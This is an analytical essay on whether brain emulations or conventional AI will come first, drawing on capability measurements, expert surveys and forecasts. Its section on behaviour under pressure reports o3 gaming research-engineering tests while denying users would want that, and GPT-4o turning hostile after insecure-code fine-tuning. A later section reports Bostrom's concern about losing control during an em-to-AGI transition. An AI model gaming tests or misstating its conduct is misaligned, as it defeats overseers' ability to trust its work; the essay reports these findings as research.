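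METR, a research organisation, measures such systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, estimate how long each takes a skilled person, and have the models try them. Models fail more often as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later measurements.

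| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between the first and third rows, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling roughly every four and a half months. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the last row is only a lower bound.

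A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings above 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, models would manage year-long software tasks in a little over two years. If progress slowed to one doubling every two years, they would take fourteen years, still probably sooner than anyone will emulate a human brain. The extrapolation could fail because year-long projects may need abilities that day-long tasks don't test.

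Success half the time is also a low standard for an employee. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) shows METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80% of the time. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the stricter standard delays any milestone by about nine months at the recent pace. Kirgis lists persistent limitations but still thinks recent gains have dramatically changed the timeline for AI's major effects. On 14 January, a researcher now at METR published forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A month later, her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

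AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish strong models. Hanson worried that people judge progress with hindsight and redefine a field around whatever went well. This is less of a concern here because Epoch set the test before any model could pass it. But the test leaves out much of what mathematicians do, including deciding which problems are worth solving.

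### Where paid work lags behind

AI's performance on paid work has improved more slowly than its test scores. The Remote Labor Index, launched in October 2025 by the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and product design. The best system at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. By July 2026, scores on the index had risen sharply with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, according to Zvi in *AI #175*.

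There is a similar gap inside the AI companies. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast that draws on this survey, says the employees probably overestimate. It also cites a private estimate that AI makes research labour in the field as a whole only 1.7 times as productive. Both figures could be right. If coding takes up 55% of researchers' time and the rest goes no faster, a fourfold gain in coding makes the whole job about 1.7 times as fast.

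Some of the lag comes from the difficulty of checking results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models often complete enormous software engineering (SWE) jobs when the results are easy to check. Results in many other jobs are harder to check. Other delays have little to do with what models can do. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano points out that new cancer drugs would still need years of clinical trials. He also sees no large drop so far in the employment of translators, customer service agents or programmers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

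This lag could help ems a little. Firms often have to reorganise before they can use AI well, but an em could take over a human worker's job as it stands. If ems arrived while firms were still adjusting to AI, the ems might for some years find work that AI could in principle do.

But the lag is not enough to save the premise. Hanson's poll suggested progress of 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, and neither the mathematics results nor the growth in task length fits that pace. For the premise to hold, AI would have to stall soon and remain stalled until someone emulated a human brain. Only an obstacle specific to AI would leave R, the progress that AI still needs when ems arrive, anywhere near ten doublings, because a general slowdown in science would delay neuroscience as well.

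### What Hanson says now

When Hanson first argued for ten doublings, he added that his argument did not depend on his estimate of a century for ems, since even if ems took many centuries, they would still come before AI built by the usual methods. The AI demonstrations of the time did not sway him, because he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for AI Impacts, reported that he still thought human-level AI was a century or more away.

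Hanson was less confident about which would come first by the time of *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview from when GPT-3 was still new. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, counting both ems and conventional AI, and offered to bet that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years. He guessed that emulation was only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

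That guess matters more for the em era than the date does. If ems and language models are the only candidates, R is above zero in only slightly more than half of the futures he considers possible. An era of ten doublings is then one of several possible outcomes, and he should no longer expect it.

Hanson has not withdrawn the premise since. In a 2023 talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, he suggested that the em era could begin in the next century. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he expects falling population to bring a long pause in innovation, and thinks that probably neither ems nor human-level AI will arrive before it. In February 2026, he wrote in *AI is Acceleration* that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effects on society. The same year, he gave a talk to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, using the full title of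 his book *The Age of Em*. But in his recent essays he largely treats AIs and ems as alternatives that would have similar effects, so less of his argument now depends on which comes first.

Hanson expects slow progress partly because of his own experience. In 1983 he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, left his physics course and moved to Silicon Valley, expecting human-level AI soon. He has seen similar excitement in every decade since. That history is a good reason to distrust impressions of a demonstration, but a weaker reason to distrust METR's measure, which compares models from different years on the same tasks.

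He prefers to track who gets paid, which is also how he judges who dominates, and he sees little reason to worry about AI displacing people until AI's share of pay is high. By this measure AI is still small. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, quotes researchers who estimate that the American AI sector produced roughly $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the national economy.

The same researchers estimate that the sector's output, adjusted for quality, is growing by about 2,600% a year. Revenue rises much more slowly because the price of any given level of AI ability keeps falling. AI's share of income is therefore a late indicator of how much work it does. Suppose people and AI each write half of a firm's 2,000-word memos. A professional who takes three hours at $200 an hour costs $600 per memo, while an AI costs at most 9 cents. AI would then receive at most 0.015% of the money spent on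 memos, despite writing half of them. Its share would become large only once people had stopped writing memos or accepted far lower wages, and by then ems would have lost the market too.

### Likeness in conversation and choice

If AI arrives before ems, the first minds to take over the world's work might still be human-like, because language models learn from human writing. Hanson's *Beware Othering AIs* (September 2026) argues that people are making AIs "in our own image, giving them our culture". He compares them to children, who need discipline while young and freedom later. Whether he is right depends on the kind of likeness, since a model could resemble people in how it talks, how it behaves under pressure, how it works inside, or what it wants.

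Models do best at conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) asked participants to chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. They chose it 36% of the time without those instructions, so a model that can pass as a person may not do so by default.

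Binz and colleagues studied people's choices rather than their talk in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Then they trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, to predict what each person chose. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose choices it had not seen.

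Centaur's average score, converted into a probability, means that it typically gave a 64% chance to the choice a person actually made. The figure was about 57% for the cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular experiments, and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Training on ordinary text had therefore already enabled Llama to predict these choices nearly as well as the specialized models. Centaur could also still predict people's choices when the team changed the story around a task or altered the task's structure.

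Critics replied that predicting people's choices is different from choosing the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall a string of 256 digits, where people typically manage about seven, and could give a reaction time of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some experiments, or replaced them with an instruction to always pick a certain letter. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted the answers people had given under the original instructions.

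The criticism matters because employers would use these minds in situations that no psychologist has tested. A person's limited memory affects her behaviour everywhere, including in jobs that do not exist yet. Centaur learned some of the effects of a limited memory without having one, so its resemblance to people could disappear when the situation changes.

### Inner workings

Researchers can now examine parts of a language model's internal processing, and some of what they find resembles what happens in animal brains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model keeps track of how many characters it has used on the line with a family of internal features, each responding to a certain range of positions. Place cells in an animal's brain work in a similar way, each firing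 when the animal is in a certain spot.

No engineer designed this arrangement, so the likeness is real. But unrelated systems often arrive at the same solution to the same problem. Octopuses and people, for example, have similar eyes, but that is little evidence of whether they have similar motives.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what the same model does when it adds 36 and 59. It uses two pathways at once:

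- one estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere around 92
- the other works out the last digit exactly, and since 6 and 9 make 15, the answer must end in 5

Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned to add from training examples, and to explain addition from what people write about it.

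People also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reach decisions, so the mismatch alone does not make the model alien. The method is a more important difference, because few people add by combining an estimate with an exact last digit. Someone who knew the model only from its explanations would predict the wrong kinds of mistake. But the same study also found that when writing rhyming verse, the model often chose the rhyme word first and then wrote a line that ended with it, as many poets do.

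If an em is an accurate emulation of a brain, it works as a brain does in every situation, including those nobody has tested, so researchers don't need to check each similarity separately. They do need to with a language model, because finding one similarity gives only limited reason to expect another.

### Uneven abilities

Language models are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A model that solves research problems in mathematics can fail at a freelance design job. In *When Will They Take Our Jobs?*, Zvi quotes Seb Krier's description of AI progress as "a jagged, continuous, arduous process".

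AI may also spend very little time near human level in any one skill. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result. METR's measure shows slower progress in software.

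If this pattern holds, conventional AI may never have a human-like mix of abilities. Its skills would reach human level in different years, and by the time the weakest did, the strongest would be far beyond it. An em starts with a human mix of strengths and weaknesses and loses it only when engineers modify its mind.

### What reinforcement learning changes

A model that learns by predicting text improves by resembling the people who wrote it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. For a mathematics problem, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it no longer matters whether a person would have reached it the same way.

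In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, to solve problems by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of human reasoning about them. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its written reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages within a single answer. For the version it intended people to use, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. This slightly reduced performance, but readers preferred the result.

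The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests a broader problem in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), which is that laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence". He objects to treating goal-driven, autonomous behaviour as a sign of intelligence, because plants and insects behave that way too. His concern fits a model that pursues a reward well but lacks the general good sense that usually comes with such ability in people. The distortion need not be permanent, since developers can also reward good sense where they can recognise it.

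### Behaviour under pressure, and motives

A model's statements can be a poor guide to its behaviour on difficult tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a set of hard research-engineering problems. In 39 of 128 attempts, the model raised its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether a user would want such behaviour, it answered no each time.

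People under pressure cheat too, and some also condemn cheating. o3's behaviour is within the human range, but its causes may not be. People who cheat usually want money or status, or fear losing a job, and an employer can influence them through pay, reputation and the law. The most likely explanation for o3's cheating is that training rewarded high scores, so the same incentives might have no effect on it.

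A model's apparent values can also change more abruptly than a person's. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. A programmer made to write insecure code for a month would be unlikely to change this way. The result suggests that a model's human-like character may be one of several that a little training can bring out.

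Hanson's comparison with children is weakest here. Parents influence a child who already has human drives from evolution. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argues that anything our biological descendants think of will stay within what human emotions allow, while digital minds have no such limit by default. A model can learn what people value from a shared culture without coming to value the same things.

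### Which likenesses a human-like era needs

Under the definition used here, a human-like mind must be near the human range in motives, abilities and ways of thinking. A system that is alien in all three would not qualify, even if it conversed fluently. Today's language models fall somewhere between human-like and alien, closest to people in conversation and furthest from them in their balance of abilities.

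Many of the practical benefits of a human-like era don't require minds that meet the full definition of human-like. Hanson's ems would keep existing institutions going because they respond to contracts, reputations and laws roughly as people do. Conventional AI could do the same if it behaved reliably under pressure, whatever went on inside it. For example, an obedient machine with few wishes of its own could honour every contract and still be quite alien. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) discusses the related question of how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe.

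Inner workings and motives matter more when circumstances change. Economists can predict how ems would react to a new law by assuming that ems want what people want, as Hanson did in his book. With conventional AI, they would have to observe what each new model did. They could not apply the book's conclusions about love, clans or retirement to language models just because those models also talk like people.

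Market pressure will probably keep AI human-like in some ways and make it less so in others. Customers want an assistant that understands them and explains itself in ordinary language, which gives developers a reason to keep conversation human-like. Firms also want workers who follow rules and don't cheat, and courts can punish firms whose workers do cheat. But no customer pays for human-like arithmetic or a short-term memory limited to seven digits, and employers would prefer workers without boredom, ambition or the wish for a raise. The Overcoming Bias reader who contrasted digital minds with our biological descendants similarly argues that people who want digital minds for jobs humans dislike will often want them to have very different emotions.

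Hanson thinks AIs start out human-like, but he also expects competition to change them. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he predicts that their cultures would quickly evolve away from ours, and he welcomes this because he thinks our culture has drifted into dysfunction.

The speed of that change may depend on how long people remain the main customers and supervisors of AI. DeepSeek accepted a small loss of performance to make its model's reasoning readable, because people were going to read it. If most AI systems worked mainly with other AI systems, developers would gain much less from making their reasoning readable to people.

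## What surveys and forecasts say about the order of arrival

Most people who forecast these technologies expect AGI to come well before anyone emulates a human brain. Emulations come first only with a slow forecast for AGI and a fairly early one for emulation, and even then their lead is much shorter than Hanson assumes.

### Which digital mind comes first

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 what kind of digital mind would come first. They found participants through research groups, AI policy organisations, professional contacts and published work on consciousness and AI welfare. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no particular expertise.

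The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. Participants divided 100% probability among three kinds of system and the possibility that nobody ever creates a digital mind. They also estimated the probability that each kind of system could in principle have experiences.

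| | First digital mind (median) | First digital mind (mean) | Could have experiences in principle (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning system | 50% | 47.1% | 70% |
| Brain simulation | 15% | 18.0% | 88% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired chips | 10% | 12.2% | 85% |
| No digital mind, ever | 20% | 24.5% | |

The means add up to 101.8%, perhaps because some people left an option blank.

Participants were more confident that a brain simulation could have experiences than that a machine learning system could, but they still thought a machine learning system was more likely to be the first to have them. Participants who commented on this mostly cited money and momentum. Companies are already building machine learning systems on a huge scale, while large brain simulation projects have missed their goals.

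Whether an em era happens depends on which systems can do the work, and a system might do every job without experiencing anything. Someone might expect AGI in 2035 and emulation in 2075, but think machine learning systems can never have experiences. She would answer that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation, even though she expects ems to arrive forty years after AGI. The 15% figure therefore probably overstates how likely participants thought it was that ems would arrive before AGI.

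Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that the first digital minds would arrive before AGI, a system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5% and the mean 30.7%. These figures include machine learning systems that have experiences but are not yet AGI. If the first digital mind were as likely to be a brain simulation in this case as it is in general, about 23%, the chance of a brain simulation arriving first and before AGI would be about 7%.

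That estimate leaves out cases where a brain simulation is the second kind of digital mind to arrive but still precedes AGI. However, participants commented that emulation would come in the distant future or after AGI, and one suggested that it would come first only if there were a coordinated moratorium on building AGI by machine learning.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Answers also varied a lot by profession. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both AI specialists and digital-minds researchers, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters.

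### Dates for a human emulation

Alexander faulted Hanson for apparently not consulting neuroscientists. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. The median participant expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median participant also gave only about a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

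The best-known earlier date is 2064. Some later papers credit it to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 framework, but it comes from a working paper that Sandberg wrote alone, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with random inputs, to show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times, varying:

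- how much detail an emulation needs
- how much a project can spend on computing, from $1 million to $1 billion
- how quickly computing becomes cheaper
- when serious work on scanning begins, and how long the scanning and neuroscience take

In each run, emulation arrives once the computers, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough. A quarter of the successful runs reach that point by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% do so before 2040.

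These dates leave out the 20% of runs in which computing stops improving before it is good enough. When those runs are included, it takes until the early 2070s for half of all runs to produce an emulation. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson mainly objected that an earlier version of the model forced the cost of computing to level off within a few decades. But when Sandberg assumed steady exponential improvement instead, the median moved later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

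Sandberg describes his model's inputs as his own guesses, and the hardware part is now out of date. Hardware is the last obstacle in 56% of his runs, but El Capitan now has enough fast memory for one em, and leading supercomputers cost less than a billion dollars, so the hardware may already exist for many plausible levels of detail. If so, the arrival date depends mostly on scanning and neuroscience, and Sandberg considered neuroscience the hardest part to estimate.

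Schons gives the earliest date, the late 2040s, but adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. His estimate assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain, assembled from data on many people, without any particular person's memories or personality. In Hanson's scenario, employers want copies of an outstanding worker who is already skilled, so the first emulation that could start an em era would probably come later than the generic one.

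In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, Muir (2026) says only that human emulation might happen "in our lifetime". By October 2025, 173 people had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) on the forecasting website Metaculus, and their combined estimate was November 2073.

### Dates for AGI

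Forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer in recent years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system.

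Large surveys give later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap between these two dates to economic deployment, which full automation requires in addition to ability. They also note that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

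*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

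### Which pairs of dates put ems first

The table compares four dates for emulation with four for AGI. Each cell shows which comes first and by how many years, with Schons's "late 2040s" counted as 2048.

| Emulation date | AGI in 2032 (Metaculus) | AGI in 2047 (AI researchers) | AGI in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Full automation in 2116 (AI researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 (Schons) | AGI by 16 | AGI by 1 | ems by 2 | ems by 68 |
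| 2064 (Sandberg) | AGI by 32 | AGI by 17 | AGI by 14 | ems by 52 |
| 2073 (Metaculus) | AGI by 41 | AGI by 26 | AGI by 23 | ems by 43 |
| 2125 (neuroscientists) | AGI by 93 | AGI by 78 | AGI by 75 | AGI by 9 |

Ems come first in four of the sixteen pairs. In one, they lead by only two years, far less than the uncertainty in either date. The other three depend on the 2116 forecast for full automation. Deployment matters because ems would keep their jobs until employers replaced them, but it is hard to see why employers would wait 69 years to use machines that already outperformed people at everything, especially if AI cost thousands of times less than an em.

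Even the leads in these three pairs are too short for the era Hanson describes. If each doubling takes fifteen years, a lead of 43 to 68 years means conventional AI is still about 3 to 4.5 doublings short of human level when ems arrive. Hanson's baseline requires ten doublings, or a lead of 150 years.

Median dates don't show the possibility that AGI will be very late or emulation very early. The next table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters by combining Sandberg's model with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. It treats the two dates as independent and spreads the experts' probability of AGI arriving between 2050 and 2100 evenly over those years.

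| When emulation arrives | Chance | Chance that AGI has not arrived by then | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2053 | 20% | 62% | 12% |
| 2053 to 2064 | 20% | 54% | 11% |
| 2064 to 2080 | 20% | 42% | 8% |
| After 2080 | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| Never | 20% | | 0% |
| Total | | | 36% |

A 36% chance that ems come first is much higher than the medians suggest, but it assumes that nothing about the brain makes emulation impossible. Multiplying it by the 40% chance that neuroscientists gave to emulation from a preserved brain reduces it to about 14%. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s, the chance would be close to zero, because hardly any of Sandberg's runs produce an emulation before 2040.

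Metaculus also has a question directly about the order, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*. In October 2025, 434 forecasters put the chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence at 1%. But if neither technology arrives before 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous and nobody wins or loses points. Forecasters therefore have no reason to consider futures in which AGI takes a century or more, which are the futures where Hanson's argument is most plausible. The 1% is good evidence that these forecasters think ems are very unlikely to arrive before AGI if either arrives before 2060, but weak evidence about what happens if AI stalls.

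### Why the two dates are not independent

Anything that slows science in general, such as a long depression, would delay both AGI and emulation. If AGI is late, emulation will therefore tend to be late too, so the 36% is probably too high.

AI can also speed up emulation. Software already traces neurons far faster than people can, though the same progress in AI also brings AGI closer. Ems might follow soon after AGI. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, puts the wait at a minimum of about a year. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 might then expect a human emulation in the 2030s, long before 2073. The gaps in the table of pairs are differences between separate forecasts, not predictions of how long ems would take to follow AGI.

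Pairing one person's AGI date with another's emulation date can reverse the order a forecaster expects. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2040 and an emulation in 2045, because she thinks AGI will do most of the research. Comparing her emulation date with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI would seem to put emulations five years ahead, although she expects them to come second. This problem affects Schons's date less, because he doubts that AI will speed up the whole emulation process much. He points to its dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

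A useful survey would ask the same people when they expect AGI, when they expect emulation, and when they would expect emulation if AGI had not yet arrived. It would also ask how long ems would keep doing most of the world's work, which none of these surveys did. Caviola and Saad asked how fast the population of digital minds would grow, but told participants to assume that the first digital mind was a machine learning system created by 2040.

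Two smaller Metaculus questions bear on the scale of an em economy. Forecasters put the cost of running the first human emulation for one subjective hour at $7,620, with a range of $138 to $381,000. If someone emulates a human brain by 2100, they expect at most about 94,000 people to be uploaded in any five-year period. The first ems would be too expensive for ordinary jobs, but the price might fall quickly. The number of uploads would not limit an em economy, because Hanson's scenario requires only about a thousand original people.

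## The courses events could take after digital minds arrive

Even if we knew which kind of mind would come first, we would not know how long human-like minds would last. AGI could replace ems slowly or all at once, or ems could change until they no longer resembled people, or prevent further change. If AGI comes first, people might still make ems afterwards. If governments feared AGI enough, they might hold it back until emulation was ready. One of these courses could also lead to another.

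### Ems first, then gradual blending

In a 2016 blog post, *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson imagines an older engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants as much influence as possible on the software of 2016. Her work fits Microsoft's framework, meaning the operating systems, tools and standards that other programmers build on. If that framework stays dominant, other programmers will keep building on her work. If a rival replaces it quickly, they will discard more of her choices as they redesign more from scratch. A young engineer with the same ambition should hope for quick replacement, because she can move to the new framework early and shape it.

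Hanson also treats human minds, together with the systems people have adapted to them, as a framework. He considers it by far the most powerful framework today, but ordinary software is improving faster. Programs sometimes take over jobs from people, who almost never take them back. If software replaces people directly, engineers will copy whatever they understand about the brain, which may not be much. By the time they understand it better, they may have invested too heavily in other designs to switch.

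If ems replace people first, Hanson expects human-like design to persist for several reasons:

- Ems would cost less than people, so for any given quality of software, designers would use minds for more tasks and programs for fewer. They would go on fitting systems for work, trade, politics and war to human minds.
- Ems would look for ways to take brain emulations apart and modify them, and would have more success than humans would have had without ems.
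- The parts that developers of conventional AI reused would fit easily into an economy of ems, so later software would contain features that began in human brains.

In *Human Legacies*, Hanson gives a more general reason to expect persistence. Most attempts to influence the distant future fade, and for billions of years the most effective method was to have descendants who had descendants. He infers that the world keeps adjusting to whatever is already common in it, which makes room for more of the same. Ems would fill the world with minds like ours. If conventional AI replaced people directly, Hanson's best guess is that its society would be organised like today's largest software systems.

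A reader of the blog post asked what lasting influence horses had on transport that would have been missing if people had gone straight from walking to cars. One reply was that horses' needs were so close to ours that people changed little to accommodate them. The example supports part of Hanson's case, since early cars looked like carriages and used roads built for carts. But engineers did not base the car's internal workings on the horse's body. Ems might similarly preserve offices, contracts and courts for a while without affecting the internal design of the machines that came next.

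Hanson also wrote before language models became useful. A conventional AI that reads and writes English can already work with documents and software made for people, so some of the continuity he expects from ems could happen without them.

Gradual blending requires conventional AI to be several doublings behind when ems arrive, and brains to be moderately hard to take apart. If nobody can separate a brain into useful parts, ems will stay human-like but contribute little to the machines that eventually replace them. If separating the parts is easy, ems may stop being human-like within a few doublings. If it is moderately hard, the change could be gradual, with no clear end to the em era. Hanson thinks it is less obvious that conventional AI would ever displace ems than that it would displace humans, because ems have more ways to improve.

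### Ems first, then a quick second transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a sharper break, in which the world goes through two transitions, from humans to ems and then from ems to AGI. Each transition is dangerous because people or ems could lose control of the new minds. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the chapter on this scenario.

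Bostrom expects the second transition to be less explosive than a direct jump from humans to AGI. Ems would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over biological humans. If the ems were also smarter than humans, they would be better at keeping the AI under control. The group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AGI without close rivals.

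But he doesn't conclude that emulation makes the future safer overall. It probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but the world still has to get through the second. He also finds ems' human origins less reassuring than others do. An emulation might be accurate enough to do paid work without being accurate enough to keep the original person's values, and human nature isn't obviously a good template.

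In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon is more optimistic about safety but not about how long ems would last. She calls emulation "not a stable state". Like Shulman in the 2008 debate, she expects emulated researchers to design AGI faster than humans could, so the em era would end in either AGI or a lasting halt to research.

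Her case for passing through an em era depends on how much subjective time the ems would have. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before any other country. If the leader in a race to AGI had a similar lead and ems running at 1,000 times human speed, those ems would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. At five times human speed, about the most that today's chips might allow, they would have twenty years, which would still be valuable but a much more ordinary advantage.

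Salamon also points out that computers would seem slower to ems than to humans. As hardware improves, AI experiments run faster and become harder for human researchers to follow. Ems would speed up along with the experiments, so they could follow them as easily as before. This holds only if ems can make as much use of better hardware as AI can, which past trends in memory and communication make doubtful.

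How quickly ems could build AGI depends on who is right in the earlier dispute about copied researchers, where plausible assumptions gave estimates from under two doublings to ten or more. A quick second transition is most likely if conventional AI is nearly finished when ems arrive, or if a rich project can put a huge number of ems to work on AGI at once. Most minds would stay human-like until that transition, after which their character would depend on how the ems had designed the AGI.

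The em stage might also never happen. Research on emulation could reveal enough about brains for engineers to build brain-inspired AI before anyone completes an em. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems in emulation would mainly bring dangerous AI closer. Bostrom has the same worry about partial success.

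### Ems changed by competition until they are no longer human-like

An em era could continue without AGI and still stop being an era of human-like minds. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how this might happen through outsourcing:

1. Some people upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as those for arithmetic, language or planning, and to connect modules from different minds.
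3. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so competition favours standard ones.
4. Uploads start to rent modules instead of using their own abilities. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose out to more efficient rivals.

Eventually an upload might rent even the module that makes its personal decisions. Bostrom suggests that human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurons. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them, the best design might be a single module, a vast colony of modules, or something as complex as a human mind but organised quite differently.

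He worries that none of these would have experiences. People generally assume that a company is not conscious, even though the people in it are. A surgeon who removes a small piece of a patient's brain does not think she has harmed a second person. A society made up only of things larger and smaller than persons might therefore be extremely rich but have no one in it who could enjoy the wealth.

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy music, jokes, love and games because such tastes once helped their ancestors to reproduce. In the future, the most successful workers might be those who do nothing but dull, intense work. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that art and play would survive as displays of quality, as the peacock's tail has. Many natural displays help to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying.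 Uploads could also have an auditor inspect their abilities directly, much as a bank today relies on an applicant's financial records rather than their expensive watch.

He is arguing against the assumption that evolution will keep producing better things because it has so far, not claiming that any of this will happen. He also grants that grouping modules into roughly human-sized minds might be the most efficient arrangement, in which case human-like ems would remain competitive.

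Ems might also enjoy their lives despite working hard. *Superintelligence 18*, another post from the reading group, notes that employers would probably copy people who liked working, that happiness might make an em work harder, and that ems would not suffer physical injuries. These are reasons to expect that ems would be contented workers, but they don't suggest that their lives would be varied.

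Selection could be fast because em wages would be close to subsistence. Suppose an ordinary em earns $1.00 and pays $1.00 in hardware rent. An edited em that does 10% more work can pay $1.10. Once enough edited ems have pushed rents up to that level, the ordinary em can no longer pay for its hardware. This need not take many generations, since a hardware owner can delete one worker and load another in its place. The human-like period might therefore last only until engineers found a series of profitable edits, even if AGI was still far away.

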